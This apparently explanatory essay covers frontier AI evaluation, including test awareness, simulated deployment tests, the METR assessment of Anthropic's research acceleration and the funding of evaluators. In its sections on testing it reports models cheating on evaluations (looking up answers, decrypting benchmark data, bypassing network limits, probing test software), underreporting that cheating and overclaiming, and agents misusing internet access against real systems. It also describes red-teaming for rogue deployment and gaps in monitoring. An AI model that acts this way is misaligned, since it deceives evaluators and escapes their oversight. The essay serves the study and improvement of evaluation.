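A model's stated belief that its situation isn't real is therefore a poor excuse for its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In an earlier UK AISI test, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute couldn't rule out that this was because the models were aware of being tested.

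### Making tests more like real use

One remedy is to build tests from real user conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations from a recent release, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each and has the new model continue it. The share of bad continuations estimates how often the model will misbehave after release.

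These simulations seem to hide the test well in plain conversations. A contributor to the forum discussion *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports that models mentioned tests less often in the simulations than in real use. The contributor attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, which make models suspicious even when the work is real.

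Agents need tools, however, and simulated tools are harder to get right. OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools, giving it a snapshot of the project's files and a record of the original session. This lets the new agent do things the original agent never did. But if the agent edits a file and the simulated tool later returns the old version, the mismatch is a clue that the environment is artificial. OpenAI expects to have to keep improving its simulations because newer models may recognize ones that earlier models did not.

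Tests can also be based on real failures. After several incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the failures into tests. Improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour once it was back in use, but OpenAI also rebuilt its other safeguards at the same time, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. Outside evaluators would struggle to copy either method because they generally can't see the private conversations and logs.

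The UK AISI made its hacking tests realistic by giving agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that agents used that access against real systems in a small number of runs. The institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. These changes were clearly necessary, but they give agents fewer of an attacker's tools and possibly more reason to suspect a test.

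### Loopholes and blocked paths

A model can get the wrong score even if it behaves the same in a test as it does elsewhere. Contamination usually happens in training, but an agent with web access can also find the answers during the test. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the benchmark's answers and tried to decrypt its data.

Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on a study in which the UK AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated at least some of the time. They looked up answers, worked around network restrictions and probed the testing software for information. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, which suggests that training affects cheating more than ability does.

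The study also shows that detecting cheating takes effort. When asked, models reported their own cheating less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning before they cheated, and others considered whether the step was cheating and went ahead anyway. The UK AISI therefore has people review the runs with the help of an AI monitor.

Newer models appear to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, while several other models were above 10%. But Fable 5.2, which hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's honeypots, exploited the flaws in an ordinary Terminal-Bench task and seemed to overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising planted traps.

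A scoring rule can also reward behavior that would be harmful in use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medical multiple-choice tests, where always guessing raises a model's score. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options will score about 70%. A doctor would be better off with a model that reports it can't answer the other 40%.

Other faults hide an agent's abilities. For example, it may hit a website's request limit or get stuck on a badly made button. If such obstacles stop a fifth of runs, an agent that would otherwise succeed 75% of the time will score 60%. Evaluators can find these cases in the logs, and *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends that maintainers search their own set-up for errors almost as an adversary would.

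A developer's safeguards can also obstruct evaluation. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about hacking, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology. Testing the public product on those subjects may therefore partly measure an older model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 also blocked about 60% fewer hacking requests than Fable 5.1, so the hacking score could rise between versions even if the underlying model had not improved. To learn what the model can do, evaluators need a version without these blocks.

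### More time, more agents and practice

Models usually do better when they can spend more computing power on a problem. Epoch AI finds that the gains are logarithmic at best, so each equal rise in the score requires multiplying computing power by the same factor.

Suppose a model scores 40% when it spends $1 per task and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in spending. A platform that spends $10 per task will report 50%, but an attacker who spends $10,000 per task will get 80%. A score at one budget is therefore a poor guide to a determined user's chances, but testing at two or three budgets would show how quickly the score rises with spending. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the same model will score 60% on the platform's $10 budget.

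Nobody knows how far such trend lines continue. Epoch AI suggests that the gains may last much longer on tasks where a model can measure its own progress than on tasks where success is hard to check. It is also unclear whether extra computing power helps more when one agent thinks for longer or when many agents share the work.

Developers already use many agents at once. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system. If 1,000 agents ran throughout, they did 192,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent almost 22 years. A test of one agent over an afternoon can't show whether such a team would succeed, because success also depends on dividing the work and combining the results.

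A deployed system might also learn from repeated attempts. Even if its weights stayed the same, it could keep notes on what worked and read them before the next try. Epoch AI points out that tests before release would then not establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. A model that fails a dangerous task on its first attempt might succeed on its fiftieth, but most benchmarks wipe its memory after each attempt.

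By August 2026, Epoch AI had found little or no learning of this kind in EBR-bench, a board game that models play repeatedly. This is only modest reassurance, because the result covers one game and predates GPT-6 Astra, which nearly mastered the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games a month later. Learning the rules within one game differs from improving over many rounds of play, but the two abilities are similar enough that Epoch AI's result needs checking on every new model.

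### What a continuous platform changes

A continuous platform is well suited to that checking. Developers usually test a model around its release, but people keep finding better scaffolds and cheaper ways to run it. A platform can retest old models with the new tools and report how far their scores have risen. If last year's models typically gained 15 points in the year after release, 15 points would be a sensible first guess at how much room to leave above a new model's score.

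Regular retesting could also show when a test stops resembling real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and production. A platform with some access to usage data could do the same across developers, and would detect if a gap that had been stable for several model generations suddenly widened.

A platform that publishes its tasks and transcripts gives developers many examples of what tests look like. Even if no task repeats, a model could learn to recognise the sealed Linux machine, the neat instructions and the hidden string to recover. It isn't known how much this has contributed so far to models' awareness of being tested. In Sonnet 4.5, the features linked to suspicion became stronger during alignment training, so developers' own training environments may matter more than what platforms publish.

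Platforms can reduce this problem by varying a task's surroundings as well as its content, and by withholding some environments. They can also measure it with the open pipeline from *EvalDetectBench*, which works with any benchmark built for Inspect, a common testing toolkit. If models can tell a new safety test from real use almost every time, the test's maintainers should fix that before they publish a score.

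## Who may test, how early, and what a result changes

A platform can retest only the models it can run, which for most platforms means models already on public sale. Developers have stronger models that they haven't released. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff were already using the most capable of its three unreleased models in their research. If a developer uses each model for four months before releasing it, and time horizons double every four months, then on release day the developer's best internal model will have about twice the time horizon of the one the platform has just received.

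A model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it, or if it acts against its developer's wishes while working on the company's own systems. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment, in which copies of the model run outside the company's control. METR's *Updates* reports that the tester found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security.

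Outsiders can sometimes test internal models if developers invite them. In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the report.

### When to test

| Stage | What a bad result can still change | Main difficulty |
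|---|---|---|
| During training | Whether to continue, and how closely to guard the weights | Later training may add abilities that the unfinished model lacks |
| Before internal use | Which staff and agents may use the model, and under what monitoring | Only the developer and its guests have access |
| Before release | The release date, the safeguards and the first customers | Testers have days or weeks, and the company wants to sell |
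| After release | Safeguards and access, unless the weights are public | Harm may already have happened |

Most outside testing happens at the last two stages. Testing after release is still worthwhile because anyone can do it and there is no deadline, but it can't protect against theft during training or misbehaviour inside the company.

Developers set their own schedules for the earlier stages. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of further improvements. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from the same year, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers models before public release, as well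 as internal agents that are a substantial advance.

Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports on its models. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits them with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. However, outside review has been slow. METR published its review of the February 2026 report's section on automated research in May, and its review of the same section in the August report on 5 November. The second review assessed how fast Anthropic's progress had been up to 15 July, nearly four months before the review was published.

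Companies can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires developers of the most capable models to run lighter tests at set points during development and complete a full risk assessment before release. They must send the EU's AI Office a report by the release date, or up to 15 working days later in some cases, and then at least every six months while the model remains among their most capable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but a developer that searches early and can't find qualified ones may go ahead without them.

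In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company could comply by giving much less time. The government also has stronger powers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell how long the testers get or what they do.

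### What fits into 30 days

Thirty days is enough to run automated benchmarks several times. It is also enough for the kind of red-teaming METR did at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, which took three weeks each time.

Human baselines take longer, but they don't require the new model. The 3,200 hours of successful work in Chan's example would take 20 people four weeks, and a well-funded platform could finish that before the model arrived.

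An uplift study can't start early because the participants have to use the model. METR's study of how early-2025 AI affected experienced software developers ran from February to June 2025, and METR published the results in July. Its November 2026 pilot was much quicker, but by the time METR published the results for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

The 30-day window therefore suits a platform that has everything ready except the model. Such a platform could measure uplift thoroughly for the previous model and use quicker tests to judge how much the new one adds. That would be a sensible compromise if the improvement is small, but not if capability jumps suddenly, because the previous model's results would then be a poor basis for judging the new one.

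### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

With longer and deeper access, evaluators can answer questions that no benchmark addresses, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company began the assessment process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's staff carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

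Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained models, and figures on computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR's team also read internal surveys and forecasts and held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Zvi quotes METR's acknowledgement that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration met the team frequently and helped with the data and analysis. Their help made the work better informed, but it also meant METR relied on the company's own experts to explain the evidence.

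The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the trend in these scores, while METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement based on everything its staff saw. Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

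METR then looked for the cause. Its staff were confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, which ruled out the simplest explanation. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who presented a podcast episode on the assessment for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, METR reasoned that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers also said in interviews that AI had sped up their areas a lot, and one described finding very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. By Anthropic's count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year.

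The timing and the interviews make AI a likely cause, but they don't show how much of the acceleration it explains. METR's figure of about 80% relies on evidence that METR could not publish. METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might slow progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant ones, but it isn't confident because its understanding changed several times as more information came in.

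Toby Ord objects that the scores allow a less dramatic reading. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left in, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also repeated the calculation using other statistical methods, using other benchmarks, and leaving out some models, and almost every version still gave a figure of around two.

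*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, lists other errors that could push the estimate either way. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look too large. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world impact. Rodriguez notes, for example, that AI's mathematics scores haven't started rising much faster even as it solves famous problems.

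### What outsiders can check

METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of its report. METR could still publish its overall conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what it had agreed to leave out.

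McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks METR is worried about. The argument is serious, but it would justify hiding almost any explanation of rapid progress, and the company making it benefits from the secrecy.

Anthropic has redacted much less on other occasions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it counted five redactions and thought that publishing those passages would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much about the risk. In the four-company pilot, METR found no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report. Secrecy seems to have become a much bigger obstacle when METR started asking what drives progress.

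Outsiders can check the part of the trend that comes from released models. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli did this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it. Outsiders cannot check the scores of the unreleased models, the 80% figure or the missing bottlenecks.

If Anthropic releases models as strong as the three internal ones, platforms can test them and compare the results with METR's trend. METR and Anthropic could also agree to publish the full report in a year or two, when its details will be less useful to competitors. Zvi supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would be quicker. Until one of these things happens, the public has to trust METR far more than METR itself considers ideal.

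### What the result changed

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets it when a single year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the company may count expected as well as observed acceleration.

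In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

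Anthropic's policy mentions comparisons with both past progress and expected progress without AI, and the choice of baseline affects the result more than small differences in the estimate. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, which is close to 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, other causes account for 0.18, so without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace. On these rough figures, its actual pace is about 1.6 times what it would be without AI, well below 2.

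On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not specify which models or how much acceleration it expected. METR's report may have influenced the decision, but the timing doesn't prove that, because Anthropic had warned on 2 November that it might meet the threshold very soon.

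Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record its critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, and do ambitious security research and more systematic alignment tests. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the February 2026 version dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if models outgrew the company's ability to keep them safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that such a commitment made little sense for one company if its competitors were racing ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi similarly reads the original filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold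 implied.

Test results have led to changes more quickly when they revealed a fault that someone could fix. In October, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when testing began, but OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company lost little by closing that gap, whereas slowing its research could have let a competitor overtake it.

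### Who pays the testers

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. It states that it does accept access and tokens from the companies it studies, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. Access also makes an evaluator dependent on a company, because an evaluator that embarrasses the company may not be invited back. The evaluator can know this without the company making any threat.

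METR's record suggests that it has resisted the pressure so far. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few participants and badly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR unprecedented access a few months later. But only evaluators that a company has invited leave such a record, so we can learn little from it about how companies choose evaluators.

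OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and there is no public evidence that it did. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. When Epoch AI ran its own test of the released version of o3, the model scored about 10%. Differences in the model version, the problems and the computing power could explain the gap, but the funding arrangement made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

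Independent testers also have far less money than the companies. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which works out to $71 million in a little over nine hours.

A shortage of people is harder to fix. METR (2025) planned to regularly assess each company as a whole instead of individual models. If each assessment takes 11 weeks, one team could assess four companies about once a year. Assessing all four every quarter would take 176 team-weeks a year, or at least four teams. Qualified people can usually earn more at the companies they would be assessing.

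### Evaluation as public infrastructure

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed a different way to pay for this work. Governments would build their own capacity to measure the abilities and effects of AI systems continuously. The economic case is similar to that for public weather forecasts. Hospitals, employers and regulators would all benefit from reliable results, but none benefits enough to pay for the whole system. Developers can afford it but have a stake in the results.

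The UK AISI is the closest existing example, since public money pays for its tests and it publishes many of the results. A government could also fund several independent groups, or charge developers a levy so that taxpayers don't subsidise safety checks for very rich companies.

One objection is that governments have their own interests. They buy AI systems, compete with other countries and may want to keep a model's hacking abilities secret for their own use. The US administration's refusal to describe its testing framework shows that government control doesn't guarantee that the public will be informed. Laws could require a platform to publish its methods and overall verdicts, but a government could still classify the most important findings.

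Governments also tend to hire slowly and pay less than AI companies. A single official test would give every developer the same target to train for. Funding several groups would help with this, but they would compete for the same few experts.

Perhaps the most practical objection is that funding doesn't give a platform the legal right to test unreleased models. Without that right, even a generously funded platform would produce better evidence only about models already on sale. The proposal makes most sense if the funding comes with that right and the law also protects companies' secrets.

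### What a standing platform would need

The platform would first need a reserve of tasks that no model has seen, because using a task exposes it. If it tested models from four developers three times a year, with 20 fresh tasks per test, it would use up 240 tasks a year, more than METR's whole revised collection of 228. Giving all four developers the same 20 tasks each time would reduce this to 60, but then a leak at one developer could spoil the test for all of them.

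Early access has to be secure for both sides. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was taken, but an organisation with early access to several companies' best models would be a much more attractive target. Such an organisation could reduce the risk by testing on the developers' own computers, as long as the developers couldn't read or keep the tasks. Early access should also include versions of the models without safeguards.

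The platform would need enough computing power to test models as serious users run them. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. In the earlier example of a model that gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in spending, that is a difference of 40 points. If developers supply the computing power for free, they can also decide when it runs out, so the platform should have its own budget or a guaranteed allowance.

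It would also need experts under contract before a model arrives, since recruiting specialists in virology or network security could easily take most of a 30-day window. The experts should mark answers without knowing which model or person wrote them. A second expert should independently mark a share of the answers so the platform can report how often its graders disagree.

Finally, everyone involved would have to agree in advance on what follows from an unclear result. METR's estimate of 1.9, for example, had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that requires a company to act when the best estimate reaches 2 would not apply to that result, but a rule that requires it to act unless the whole interval is below 2 would. Both rules are defensible, so a company that chooses between them after seeing the result can choose the one that lets it do nothing.

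A better rule would weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. If the interval describes the uncertainty fairly, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Suppose that failing to act on a real danger is four times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions. Precautions are then worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 20%, so the company should take them. People will disagree about the factor of four, but they can debate it before anyone knows which answer suits which company.

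The rule also has to cover unfinished tests. If a release can go ahead before testers finish, the developer gains by granting them access late. Limiting the release to a few monitored customers until testing is complete gives the developer a reason to help testers early. Testers could abuse this power to delay a full release, or could be slow, so the limits should expire after a fixed period unless the testers can show that the developer caused the delay or present specific evidence of danger.
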